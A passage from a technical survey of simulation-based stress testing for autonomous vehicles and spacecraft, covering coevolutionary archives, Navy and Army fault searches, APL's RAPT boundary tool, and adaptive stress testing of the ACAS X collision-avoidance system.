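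Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew brought together three remedies in 1997. In the simplest, which they called the hall of fame, the algorithm saves the best individual from every generation and tests new players against a sample of these old champions as well as their current opponents.

Adding a fourth tactic, D, to the circle shows the effect. D beats A and B but loses to C. If Red is using C at the moment, D loses every contest and dies out, while B beats C and spreads. But if Blue's tactics also have to face an archive of Red's old A, B and C, D wins two out of three contests against the archive, and B gets the usual 50%. If the archive counts for enough in the score, D survives, and Blue has a tactic that beats more of Red's tactics.

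The archive grows by one champion per generation, so playing all of them soon takes a lot of computation. After 500 generations, 50 evaders would need 25,000 chases to meet every archived pursuer once, ten times as many as they need to meet all 50 current pursuers. Testing each evader against a random sample of ten champions instead adds 500 chases.

Rosin and Belew's second remedy, competitive fitness sharing, changes the value of a win. Each opponent is worth one point, and everyone who beats that opponent shares the point equally:

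fitness of an evader = the sum, over the pursuers it escapes, of 1 / (number of evaders that escape that pursuer)

Suppose there are ten evaders and four pursuers. Nine of the evaders escape from pursuers 1, 2 and 3 but not from pursuer 4. The tenth escapes only from pursuer 4. If each escape earns one point, the nine score 3 each and the tenth scores 1, so the only evader that can escape from pursuer 4 will probably disappear. With sharing, the evaders that escape from the same pursuer split one point, so each of the nine gets 3 × 1/9, or 0.33, and the tenth gets a full point.

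The fitness sharing on Dawn required JPL's engineers to decide which scenarios counted as similar. Rosin and Belew's version avoids that decision by basing similarity only on who beats whom. Two evaders with completely different rules count as similar if they escape from the same pursuers, which is usually what matters.

The third remedy, shared sampling, is a way to choose opponents. If there's time for only five test pursuers, for example, shared sampling picks pursuers that catch different evaders rather than the same ones, so that the small sample covers more of the weaknesses in the evader population.

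Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, combined all three techniques to evolve neural networks that play Go. They did this for much the same reason as Reynolds, because they didn't want to depend on an existing Go program as the opponent.

These remedies make forgetting less likely, but none of them guarantees progress. A hall of fame contains only opponents that have already evolved, so it won't include an attack from below if the pursuers never discovered one. Fitness sharing can't preserve an ability that the population has already lost. Still, the hall of fame at least is easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out.

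### Contests between generations

An archive can also help measure what happened in a run. In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed a chart for this called CIAO, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". After the run, the simulator tests the best evader from each generation against the best pursuer from every earlier generation, and the chart shows each result as a shaded square. A second chart does the same for the pursuers.

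If the evaders have really improved, later ones should do well against earlier pursuers from every generation. A cycle would instead produce stripes of wins and losses. For example, the evader from generation 300 might beat the pursuers of generations 250 to 299, lose to those of 200 to 249, and beat those of 150 to 199. The ordinary scores would not show these stripes because they come only from contests within a generation.

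For a run of 200 generations, one chart requires 19,900 pairings. At a minute each, these take about two weeks to simulate, or longer if chance affects the outcome and each pairing needs several chases. A tester can make a rough chart from only 190 pairings by using every tenth generation, though it may miss a fast cycle.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* distinguishes local progress against current opponents, historical progress against past ones, and global progress against opponents in general, including those the population has never met. Populations caught in the circle of tactics constantly make local progress but no historical or global progress. Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress, because an evader might beat every pursuer in its own history and still lose to a pursuer from a separate run that began with a different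 random population.

Separate runs offer an easy way to estimate global progress. The tester runs the whole process five times from different random populations, then tests the best pursuers from four of the runs against the evader from the fifth. That evader did not evolve against these pursuers. But all the runs use the same simulator and scoring formula, so the pursuers may all have missed the same attack.

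### Opponents that stay the same

In the missile work, Secretan and Schiavone report, researchers at NRL gave SAMUEL a hand-written evasion plan that worked 75% of the time and evolved it into one that worked 95% of the time. The two figures were directly comparable because the missile never changed. In coevolution the opponents change too, so success rates from different generations are not directly comparable unless researchers also test against a fixed opponent.

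After the evolution had finished, Nelson tested the best Capture the Flag controllers against a hand-written controller, in tournaments of 240 games in each of three mazes. The best evolved controllers won a modest majority of games in a large tournament in a challenging maze. Nelson also had champions from generation 50 onwards play the same hand-written controller, which showed how performance changed during the run. Six earlier champions also played the champion from generation 650.

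If two equally good controllers play 240 games without draws, each will usually win between 105 and 135 of them, so a controller needs more than 135 wins before the result is much evidence that it is better.

Researchers still train pursuers and evaders against each other. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pursuing drone and an evading drone learn by reinforcement learning instead of a genetic algorithm. The drones repeatedly adapted to each other before their scores levelled off. The paper describes this as a sign that the pair was approaching a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

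That is a reasonable interpretation, but flat scores can also mean that both sides have stopped learning for some other reason. The researchers therefore compared the trained drones with fixed methods. The fixed pursuers either flew straight at the target or followed a more refined classical guidance rule. The fixed evaders either hovered in place or followed a rule that pushed them away from the pursuer and the walls. The fixed methods and the trained drones received the same information about the opponent, its position and velocity, so better sensors could not explain any difference in performance.

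For a tester, an evolved evader is therefore evidence about the pursuers it met and others much like them. A 95% escape rate in the last generation may mean that the evader is excellent or that the pursuers are poor. To find out which, the tester needs to run the evader against a fixed set of opponents, preferably including a few hand-written pursuers, champions from different stages of the run, and pursuers from separate runs.

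At least part of that set has to stay out of the evolution. If a hall of fame helps to score the evaders, they may learn the habits of the pursuers in it, and a final test against those same pursuers would overstate how well the evaders perform.

Evolved attackers are easier to use than evolved defenders. If an attacker defeats the controller that the Navy intends to use, the tester has found a weakness in that controller, even if the attacker's skill is narrow or its population was cycling through the same strategies. The tester can save the attacker unchanged and run it again after each repair, as with a fault scenario.

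The fixed set still tests the controller only in simulation. Secretan and Schiavone report that SAMUEL's herding rules succeeded 86% of the time in simulation but only 67% of the time with real robots, partly because of communication errors and because the shepherd lost track of the sheep.

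## Later use in Navy, NASA and Army testing, 2007 to 2026

From 2007, engineers used guided searches to look for failures in a warship's cooling plant, a NASA spacecraft, drones, underwater vehicles and Army convoy software. The Army work cites NRL's fault search, but most of the other papers don't. This suggests that engineers reinvented the method more often than they learned it from NRL, though those who didn't cite NRL's work may still have known about it.

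### A cooling plant that misread its own damage

Warships pump chilled water to equipment that would otherwise overheat. In the 2000s the Navy was planning ships on which software would diagnose damage to the cooling system and reroute the water automatically. In *Using Genetic Algorithms for Naval Subsystem Damage Assessment and Design Improvements* (2007), McCubbin, Scheidt and colleagues searched for small amounts of damage that would defeat this software. They worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the company Icosystem, and the Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work.

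The tests used a computer model of a small-scale cooling plant that Navy engineers had built in Philadelphia. In each run, the simulator broke a chosen set of valves, pipes, chillers and pumps. One program then worked out from the sensor readings what had broken, and another had a single chance to reroute the water. The score was the total of points for equipment that still had cooling. A healthy plant scored 57, so the genetic algorithm looked for sets of failures that led to low scores.

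The team allowed only three broken parts at a time, because the search could otherwise have shut down the plant by breaking everything. The plant had 70 parts, which makes 54,740 possible sets of three. Each run of the search tried at most 750 sets, and all five runs found at least one that shut down the entire plant. The team didn't try random sets for comparison, so it's hard to know how much the algorithm helped. For example, if one set in 200 shuts down the plant, 750 random tries will find one about 98% of the time.

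Three parts rarely wear out at the same moment, so the team next looked for failures that were both severe and likely. Each type of part had an average time between failures, such as 20 days for a pump, 30 for a valve and 180 for a pipe. The formula multiplied these times together:

score = (1 + points left) × (days between failures of the first broken part) × (the same for each further broken part)

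Low scores were again better. The table shows some of the team's results, with the points left worked out from the formula.

| Broken parts | Points left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 |
| One pump | 57 | 1,160 |
| One valve | 50 | 1,530 |
| Two valves | 54 | 49,500 |
| Two valves and a pipe | 0 | 162,000 |

All five runs settled on a plant with nothing broken. The algorithm had followed the scoring formula correctly, but the formula could never have favoured the combinations of faults the team wanted to find. Even the least reliable parts lasted 20 days on average, so any two failures multiplied the score by at least 400. A pair of failures that shut down the whole plant would have scored 400 at best, far worse than the 58 for no damage.

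The team fixed this by scoring severity and likelihood separately. The algorithm then returned a range of scenarios for the engineers to choose from. No other scenario in the population beat any of these on both scores. One of the returned scenarios, a broken pipe together with a broken valve, left only 20 of the 57 points. A tester looking for small, harmful sets of faults could likewise score damage and the number of faults separately, without having to choose a weight between them.

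McCubbin and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to redesign the plant. It had 16 flow meters, and the algorithm chose which ones to keep. It judged each layout on five damage scenarios that an earlier search had found by simulating explosions. The best layout had only two flow meters:

| Damage scenario | Points left with 16 flow meters | Points left with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 57 |
| 2 | 31 | 31 |
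| 3 | 31 | 31 |
| 4 | 46 | 57 |
| 5 | 46 | 57 |

In scenario 1 the control software shut the plant down because some of the sensor readings had misled the diagnosis program, not because the explosion had disabled the plant. An engineer who looked only at the pipes and valves would have missed this. Removing sensors is an odd fix, since a better diagnosis program would presumably make good use of all 16, but the result did show that the weakness was in the diagnosis program.

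A layout chosen on five scenarios might do badly on others, so the team ran the damage search again on the new design. In five runs, the search found no damage that shut down the whole plant, although it still found damage that disabled a good part of it. McCubbin and colleagues noticed that they were alternating by hand between evolving damage and evolving defences, and suggested competitive coevolution as the next step. They built on a 2004 study by Anderson, Bonabeau and Scott of the pipes that supply a ship's fire hoses, and did not cite NRL.

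### Ninety-four tests on Dawn

JPL's engineers tried a genetic algorithm on the Dawn probe in 2010, while the spacecraft was on its way to the asteroid Vesta. The algorithm had already outperformed random choice in replays of archived results, but each test in a live campaign took about two hours.

The program described each scenario as a sequence of choices: mission phase, spacecraft part, fault type and fault details. Each choice limited the ones after it. If mutation changed the mission phase, the old fault might no longer be possible, and the program had to pick a new one at random. A small change could thus produce a completely different test, which defeats the purpose of mutation. The engineers therefore made mutations much more common in the later choices than in the earlier ones.

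Barltrop and colleagues hoped to run at least 1,000 scenarios over three months. They ended up with two weeks and ran 94 scenarios, or about six generations of 15. Runs kept ending at random because of a bug in the test equipment that they had identified but didn't understand.

With so few results, a single high score could easily be luck, so the engineers looked for features that many high-scoring scenarios shared. They compared how often each feature appeared with how often it would appear in randomly chosen valid scenarios, and flagged those that appeared at least twice as often as expected. If chance would put a certain fault in 5 of the 94 scenarios and it turned up in 12, selection had evidently favoured it.

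For each feature, they also averaged the scores of all the scenarios containing it and subtracted two standard deviations. This picks out features whose scores are consistently high and ranks lower those that happened to be present in one bad run. It works poorly for a feature that appears only once, because a single score has no spread to subtract. The top feature on this measure, a failed bearing in one of the wheels that turn the spacecraft, appeared in only one scenario.

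The flagged features pointed to three classes of flaw. Two were the mistakes in the scripts that checked the radio link and the Sun angle. Three of the four features that led to the radio mistake directly controlled the radio part of the scenario. The three that led to the Sun-angle mistake all involved the Sun sensors. The third class was possible faults in the spacecraft's own behaviour. The spacecraft had set up hardware in ways listed as dangerous or risky in the operating rules, or had left out required configuration steps. The engineers were still investigating these possible faults when they published.

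Barltrop and colleagues took the discovery of the two scripting mistakes as good evidence that the method works, with some justification. The algorithm led the engineers to the faulty scripts without being given the location of the mistakes.

But scoring mistakes do more harm in a guided search than in random testing. If a script wrongly gives high scores to radio faults, a random sampler tries them no more often, but a genetic algorithm breeds from them, so each generation spends more of its tests on a problem the spacecraft doesn't have. This is a serious waste on equipment that can run only 12 tests a day. Before a campaign, testers should run the scoring code on old results that engineers have judged by hand. If they find a mistake later, they should correct it and rescore the population before continuing.

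Barltrop and colleagues expected the Dawn project to resume testing soon with corrected scripts. Their paper doesn't cite NRL.

### A comparison with every possible test

When a search finds a bad scenario, testers may not know whether a much worse one exists. Betts and Petty (2016), in *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software*, dealt with this by choosing a problem in which they could test every combination. A simulated drone tried to fly through an entryway, and each test case combined its initial conditions with a sequence of faults. Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues (2024) report in *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* that the control software came from a DARPA drone programme.

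Betts and Petty compared two search methods with random generation of test cases, which they describe as the most common method in use. One was a genetic algorithm. The other was surrogate-based optimization, which fits a quick approximation to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. Both searches did better than random generation at finding the single most challenging test case and at finding a set of fifty test cases with a high average difficulty.

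This comparison makes the study some of the better evidence for the method, and NRL's abstracts mention nothing like it. The study doesn't show how well the searches would work in a space too large to test completely, which is where a tester would need them. The average over fifty cases is also a slightly odd measure, since fifty versions of one crash could score as well as fifty different crashes.

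Betts and Petty's idea of searching over starting conditions and faults together is close to the 1990s work, though their abstract doesn't mention NRL.

### Boundaries instead of worst cases

A Navy test range can put an underwater vehicle in the water only a limited number of times, so it has to choose those tests well. APL built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help, with funding from the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center. RAPT runs large numbers of simulations and recommends a few scenarios for the range to try.

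Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) designed the tool described in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* to find performance boundaries rather than the worst scenarios. At these boundaries, a small change in the conditions causes a large change in what the vehicle does. For example, moving an obstacle slightly might close a narrow channel, so that a vehicle that would have got through turns back or collides.

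A test near the boundary teaches engineers more because its result is uncertain. If everyone can predict that a vehicle will fail in a 10-knot current, a live test in that current teaches them little and risks losing the vehicle. Comparing two tests on either side of the boundary also helps explain the failure, because the tests differ only slightly. Engineers searching for the boundary don't have to combine everything they care about into one score, as they would in a search for the worst case.

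*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes a pair of scenarios at one boundary in a simulated vehicle's performance. The vehicle had to survey several areas and surface during a set time window to transmit its data. In one scenario, it used up fuel trying to get around a barrier and never finished the survey, but it broke no safety rules. In the other, the time window was shorter, so the vehicle gave up on the barrier sooner and had enough fuel to finish. It then got stuck between the barrier and a no-go area, and had to cross the no-go area to get home. A search for the worst case would probably have missed both scenarios, since each was a partial success.

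NRL's two searches were, in effect, also searches for boundaries, because removing a fault from a minimal set or adding one to a maximal set changes the outcome. RAPT applies the same idea to continuous variables, such as position, time and battery charge.

The disadvantage is that RAPT runs few simulations far from a boundary. Suppose a vehicle fails mildly in currents above 2 knots and sinks in currents above 6, and the engineers score only success or failure. RAPT would concentrate its simulations near 2 knots and might never distinguish the sinking from the mild failure.

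### How RAPT finds a boundary

The test engineer first lists everything that may vary and the criteria for judging the outcome. For the underwater vehicle, the main criteria were whether it completed its mission and whether it stayed safe, which gives four possible outcomes.

The next step is adaptive sampling, in which RAPT runs a batch of simulations, fits a model to the results, and uses the model to choose the next batch. It gives priority to places where the outcome seems to change sharply and to places far from any earlier test. Without the second criterion, it would keep returning to the first boundary it found.

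The 2017 version used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts the result of an untried scenario and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A later version treated a scenario as worth trying if the nearest earlier tests were far from it and had different outcomes from one another. Neither version is a genetic algorithm, because neither uses crossover or mutation.

After the simulations, RAPT groups scenarios that have the same outcome and lie close together. It does this by clustering, which doesn't require the groups to be defined in advance. For each scenario, it then finds the nearest one in a group with a different outcome. If the two are close enough, RAPT shows them to the engineer as a boundary pair.

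Mullins tested the later version on an artificial problem with three variables and known boundaries. After 3,000 samples, 12% of its samples lay close to a boundary, compared with 3.5% when samples were spread evenly. Mapping the boundaries took 12,100 samples with the later version and 26,200 with evenly spread samples.

The gain was smaller on the simulated underwater vehicle, which had 18 variables. Mullins submitted a million runs for each method. Adaptive sampling produced at least 50% more samples on the rarer kinds of boundary, but the two scenarios in a pair were only 4% to 8% closer together. APL had written the vehicle's software and deliberately made its decisions imperfect so that all four outcomes would occur. Good software might have fewer boundaries, and they might be harder to find.

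Random effects blur the boundaries between scenarios with different outcomes. An underwater vehicle can't receive GPS signals, so it estimates its position from its own movements, and the error grows over time. If it passes close to a no-go area, it may enter the area in one run of a scenario and miss it in the next. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, ran each of 40,000 scenarios ten times to study this effect. As they increased the drift in the vehicle's position estimate, the boundaries widened until nearly every scenario lay on one, and the results were no longer useful.

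They avoided this by using measurements such as the closest distance to a waypoint instead of pass or fail. A vehicle that just clips a no-go area and one that just misses it get opposite safety results, but their distances are almost the same. The distance changes much more when the vehicle decides to turn back early. Boundaries based on distance therefore reflect decisions more than chance, and they stayed sharp even when drift kept making the vehicle miss its target.

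Clustering the runs by many measurements at once was slow, so Mullins and colleagues arranged the measurements in a tree. Mission success, for instance, depends on reaching each survey area, which depends on distances and times. RAPT first groups the runs by overall results, then splits each group by more detailed measurements. This cut the time needed to sort the runs by all 66 detailed measurements from about two hours to about 20 seconds.

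Neither of the APL articles on RAPT cites NRL. They don't cite the chilled-water study either, although it came from the same laboratory.

### Five boundaries in the water

In November 2017, the team took RAPT to the Naval Undersea Warfare Center at Keyport, Washington, to see whether boundaries found in simulation also existed in the water. The vehicle was an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped craft about a metre and a half long that ran APL's own software. The team had measured how it moved in the Chesapeake Bay and used the results to improve the simulator.

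RAPT generated 150,000 scenarios, of which about 123,000 ran successfully. The vehicle completed its mission in 93% of them but broke a safety rule in 57%. Most of the boundary pairs were not very interesting, because the vehicle took nearly the same path in both scenarios and happened to touch a no-go area in one. Mullins searched the detailed measurements for pairs in which the vehicle made different decisions in the two scenarios, and picked five.

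The range allowed only 24 runs, so the team planned to run each of the ten scenarios twice and keep four runs for surprises. Before the trip, the team also simulated 2,000 small variations of each scenario. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the original data had indicated, and several were near other boundaries that the first search had missed. The team prepared altered versions of two of the pairs in case the vehicle behaved differently in the water.

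The tide data bore almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle didn't move at the simulated speed. Mullins gives conflicting accounts of whether it was faster or slower. These errors shifted all the boundaries in much the same way, as if the vehicle had started with more battery charge and had later deadlines.

| Difference between the two scenarios | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| The vehicle does or doesn't enter a no-go area near its first waypoint | Matched the simulation |
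| It does or doesn't give up on a waypoint close to a no-go area | Same decision, but a different route afterwards |
| It does or doesn't leave the survey early to transmit | Appeared after the team changed the transmission windows |
| It does or doesn't go back to the survey after transmitting | Appeared after the team reduced the starting charge, though the vehicle came home earlier than predicted |
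| Transmitting first does or doesn't leave enough charge to finish | Matched, in one run of each scenario |

Bad weather prevented a second run of the last pair.

Mullins counts all five as successes because either the original search or the extra simulations had predicted every behaviour that occurred. That standard is generous, since the extra simulations predicted several behaviours for some scenarios. By a stricter count, two pairs matched as planned, one matched in the decision that mattered, and two needed adjustment by hand. This is still a good result for a simulator with the wrong tides, because the boundaries also existed in the real vehicle, though some had moved.

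The trial was easier than a normal test in one respect, because the barriers existed only in software and a simulated sonar detected them. The Iver2 had no sonar, and the team had no practical way to put large obstacles in the water. The trial therefore tested the vehicle's movement and decisions, but not its ability to detect obstacles. It also didn't compare RAPT's ten scenarios with ten chosen by the range's own engineers.

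Mullins describes the trial as the first use of search-based testing to design field tests. The team left the software at Keyport for the range to use on other underwater vehicles.

### Corrupted messages in Army vehicles

The University of Michigan's work with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center returned to genetic algorithms. Hickey and colleagues cite NRL's 1993 article by Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong, and describe its scoring in more detail than its abstract does. By their account, a tester could score a scenario by the difference between the controller's response and an ideal one, or search for "interesting" scenarios, in which very little fault activity causes the mission to fail or destroys the vehicle. They preferred the second approach because working out an ideal response for every scenario takes a lot of effort.

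They also discuss Betts and Petty's drone tests, so their 2024 paper is one of the few sources that cover both the 1990s method and related later methods.

Their own method tampers with the messages inside the vehicle's software. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs exchange messages such as "the vehicle is here" or "drive at this speed". The testers insert another program between the sender and the receiver. It can drop messages or change the numbers in them, starting at a chosen moment and for a chosen length of time. These faults can imitate a broken sensor, a bad connection or an enemy attack. The program under test doesn't need any changes.

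A monitoring script gives each run a severity score according to how it ends:

| How the run ends | Severity |
|---|---|
| The vehicle reaches its target | 0 |
| It takes too long | 0.6 |
| It stops and stays still | 0.8 |
| It collides or enters a forbidden area | 0.9 |
| The software crashes | 1.0 |

If severity were the only score, the population might fill up with software crashes. The genetic algorithm therefore pursued two other goals at the same time. It favoured scenarios unlike any it had already tried, and it favoured an even mix of the four kinds of failure. The formula for the mix was:

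score = (1 − √|share − 0.25|)¹⁰

The share is the proportion of the generation's failures that ended the same way as this run. The penalty for imbalance is steep. If 20 runs all fail, each collision scores 1 when there are 5 collisions but only 0.08 when there are 6.

An even mix of failures gives an engineer examples of every problem but doesn't show how common each one is. Software that collides often and crashes only under unusual conditions could produce the same mix as software that often does both.

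The 2024 demonstration used a simple simulator adapted from a programming tutorial, not the Army's software. The algorithm controlled 23 settings, including the starting point, the position of an obstacle and the altered messages. It ran 20 scenarios in each of 15 generations. Many runs in the first, random generation succeeded, but every run in the last generation failed, with the failures divided fairly evenly among the four kinds.

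This shows that the search got better at causing failures. It doesn't show that 300 guided runs found more kinds of failure than 300 random runs would have, because the random generation contained only 20 runs. None of the three goals rewarded small changes to the messages, although Hickey and colleagues had liked that feature of NRL's approach. A crash doesn't reveal much of a weakness if it happens because the vehicle's speed commands were replaced with nonsense.

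By 2026, Hickey and Vlahopoulos had moved to more realistic software and faults. They tested the Robotics Technology Kernel, the Army's software for driving ground vehicles, in a simulated convoy. The lead vehicle followed a fixed path and the software drove the one behind it. The genetic algorithm could block the follower's GPS data, shift its reported position by a constant distance, or make the reported position drift further and further from its true position. It also set each attack's start time, duration and strength.

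The follower failed by falling too far behind, running out of time, wandering off the path, or finishing the route badly. In the last generation, a shift of as little as 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to cause a failure. After a minute, the reported position would be wrong by about 7 metres. Errors of this size are much more worrying than random nonsense in the messages, because a receiver could plausibly produce them and the software might not notice them.

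Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that the failures caused by drift resemble behaviour seen in testing with GPS errors, so they are less likely to be a quirk of the simulator. Their abstract gives no figures for the advantage over random fault injection. An engineer who changes how the follower checks its GPS position can still repeat the 1.1-metre shift to see whether the change has helped.

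## Falsification and adaptive stress testing compared with the 1990s method

Hickey and Vlahopoulos still used a genetic algorithm in 2026, but many researchers who test cars, aircraft and robots in simulators now use other search methods. Corso and colleagues group this work by what the tester wants to know. In falsification, the tester looks for any input that makes the system under test violate a stated requirement. In most-likely failure analysis, the tester looks for the most probable violation, and in failure-probability estimation, the tester estimates how often violations would happen. NRL's search for harmful faults was close to falsification, but its search for the most faults a vehicle could tolerate has no counterpart among these tasks.

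Researchers in this field call the inputs disturbances. A disturbance is anything outside the system's control that can change from one run to the next, such as a gust of wind, a noisy sensor reading or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The faults in NRL's tests would count as disturbances too.

### Scoring a run against a written requirement

Testers who invent a scoring formula can easily get it wrong. The formula for the Navy's cooling plant, for example, gave its best score to a plant with nothing broken. In falsification, the tester often writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for describing how quantities change over time, and a program calculates the score from that requirement.

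The requirement "always keep at least d metres apart" looks like this:

□ (distance − d ≥ 0)

The square means "at every moment of the run". Researchers call the resulting score robustness, and here it is the smallest margin that occurs during the run:

robustness = the minimum, over all times t, of (distance at time t − d)

Suppose two drones must stay at least 50 metres apart, and the simulator records the distance between them once a second:

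| Run | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 90 | 64 | 53 | 61 | 88 | 53 − 50 = 3 |
| B | 118 | 84 | 57 | 46 | 55 | 80 | 46 − 50 = −4 |

Run A meets the requirement with 3 metres to spare, and run B violates it by 4 metres. The search looks for runs with lower robustness, so run A is a good starting point even though the drones passed the test. The in-between scores in the landing example served the same purpose, but a person had to devise them.

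The same method works for longer requirements. The margin for "and" is the smaller of the two conditions' margins, the margin for "or" is the larger, and the margin for "eventually" is the largest over time. Corso and colleagues give an aviation example in which two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. The margin at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), and the robustness is the smallest of these margins during the flight.

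This example also shows a problem with units. If two aircraft are 900 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically, the margin is 400. If they are 490 feet apart horizontally and 190 feet vertically, it is 90. But aircraft closing head-on at 800 feet per second cover 400 feet in half a second, while an aircraft descending at 25 feet per second needs 3.6 seconds to cover 90 feet. The pair with the larger margin may reach a violation much sooner. Dividing each distance by its usual range helps, but the tester may not know that range in advance.

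Robustness also depends only on the worst moment. If a disturbance brings the drones in run A closer together at 1 second but leaves them 53 metres apart at 3 seconds, the score stays at 3 and doesn't reflect the progress. Some researchers replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, so that other moments also affect the score slightly.

A person still has to choose the requirement. The drones could keep 50 metres apart by never taking off, so the tester probably also wants them to reach their destination. That second requirement needs a deadline, because without one the drones might still arrive after the run ends, and no finite run could violate it.

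### Looking for failures that could plausibly happen

A search for low robustness ignores how likely a failure is. In traffic this is a serious weakness, because another car can nearly always swerve into the system's path at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances leading to failure.

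Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Here the program chooses the disturbances, one time step after another. The reward has three cases:

- If the run ends in a failure, the reward is a fixed amount, R.
- If the run ends without a failure, the reward is minus the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure.
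- At every earlier step, the reward is log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance x when the simulation is in state s.

The reward uses logarithms because they turn the product of successive disturbances' probabilities into a sum, and rewards are added up. Suppose two sequences of gusts both crash an aircraft. One has three gusts with a probability of 0.1 each, so its overall probability is 0.001 and its logarithms add up to −6.9. The other has two ordinary gusts with a probability of 0.9 each and an extreme one with a probability of 0.0001. Its logarithms add up to −9.4, so the first sequence gets the higher reward.

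The tester still has to balance the parts of this reward. Suppose R is 0, a collision requires disturbances whose logarithms add up to −40, and those on a harmless flight, where the aircraft pass 600 feet apart, add up to −20. With distances in feet, the harmless flight earns −620, which is worse than the collision's −40. In nautical miles, 600 feet is about 0.1, so the harmless flight earns −20.1 and the program would learn to avoid collisions.

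The probabilities must also come from experts or data. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, which suits gusts better than broken parts. If an altimeter has a 1% chance of a wrong reading at each step, a fault that lasts ten steps has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under this assumption. A real altimeter that fails will often stay broken, so the true probability is much closer to 1%. A tester can search for lasting faults by making the fault part of the simulator's state, so that its probability counts only once.

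### Near-collisions between simulated aircraft

Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing it to replace the older TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

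The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model of radar data covering the whole US airspace provided the probabilities of these manoeuvres. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system, responding five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones.

The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program whose internal state they could not access, so they could not save a flight partway through and resume it. Instead, the search selected seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same manoeuvres, so the simulator could return to any point by replaying the flight from the beginning.

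The search arranged these partial flights in a tree, with a branch for each seed it had tried. To choose among existing branches, it took the one with the highest value of

estimated reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to that point in the flight and n the number of times the search has taken that branch. The second term favours neglected branches. With c at 100, as in these experiments, a branch taken 5 times in 100 visits gets a bonus of 96, and one taken 50 times gets a bonus of 30. This lets the search keep a promising first half of a flight and vary what follows. A genetic algorithm like the Navy testers' scores only whole flights, so it can't tell directly which half was the promising one.

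The tree search ran 2,000 simulated flights for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18 of the encounters. With three aircraft, it found them in 25 out of 100. Lee and colleagues also ran plain random sampling on the two-aircraft encounters for the same time on the same laptop, and it found none. Matching the running time makes the comparison fair because it includes the tree search's extra calculation time.

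Most of the near-collisions had several causes, which supports NRL's decision to look for combinations. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude while one pilot was still reacting to the first instruction. That pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover.

Some of the three-aircraft cases exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinated. The systems exchanged messages in pairs to agree on which aircraft would climb and which would descend. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages normally stays level while the others go around it. But in these cases all three aircraft received contradictory messages and then had instructions to hold the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

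Many of the other cases required pilots to fly in ways that real pilots rarely do, such as suddenly diving towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues believe these cases are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings pilots get. "Most likely" therefore means most likely according to the model, and someone who knows how pilots behave still has to review the results.

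The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search for finding flights in which only one of them failed. They tried 2,700 starting positions when looking for flights in which only ACAS X failed and 2,700 when looking for flights in which only TCAS failed, and kept the ten best flights from each search.

| System that failed while the other succeeded | Flights with a near-collision | Starting positions they came from |
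|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues cite the 39% difference in flights as reassuring. Starting positions are a better basis for comparison, because ten flights from the same start may be very similar. If the two systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 about once in 20 comparisons. This is modest support for ACAS X. The much larger studies with random sampling, one of which covered 75 million encounters, are stronger evidence that it is safer.

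The findings went to the ACAS X developers and became part of the case for certification, and the standards body RTCA accepted the system in September 2018. The NRL abstracts don't report a comparable practical result for the fault search.

### How often the system would fail

Even with a list of likely failures, a tester does not know how often the system will fail. For self-driving cars, road tests are too slow to measure this. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a car would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it is 20% safer than an average human driver.

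Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate a small probability from far fewer runs. The tester deliberately makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum, over the runs that fail, of p(x) / q(x)

Here N is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of scenario x in real operation, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

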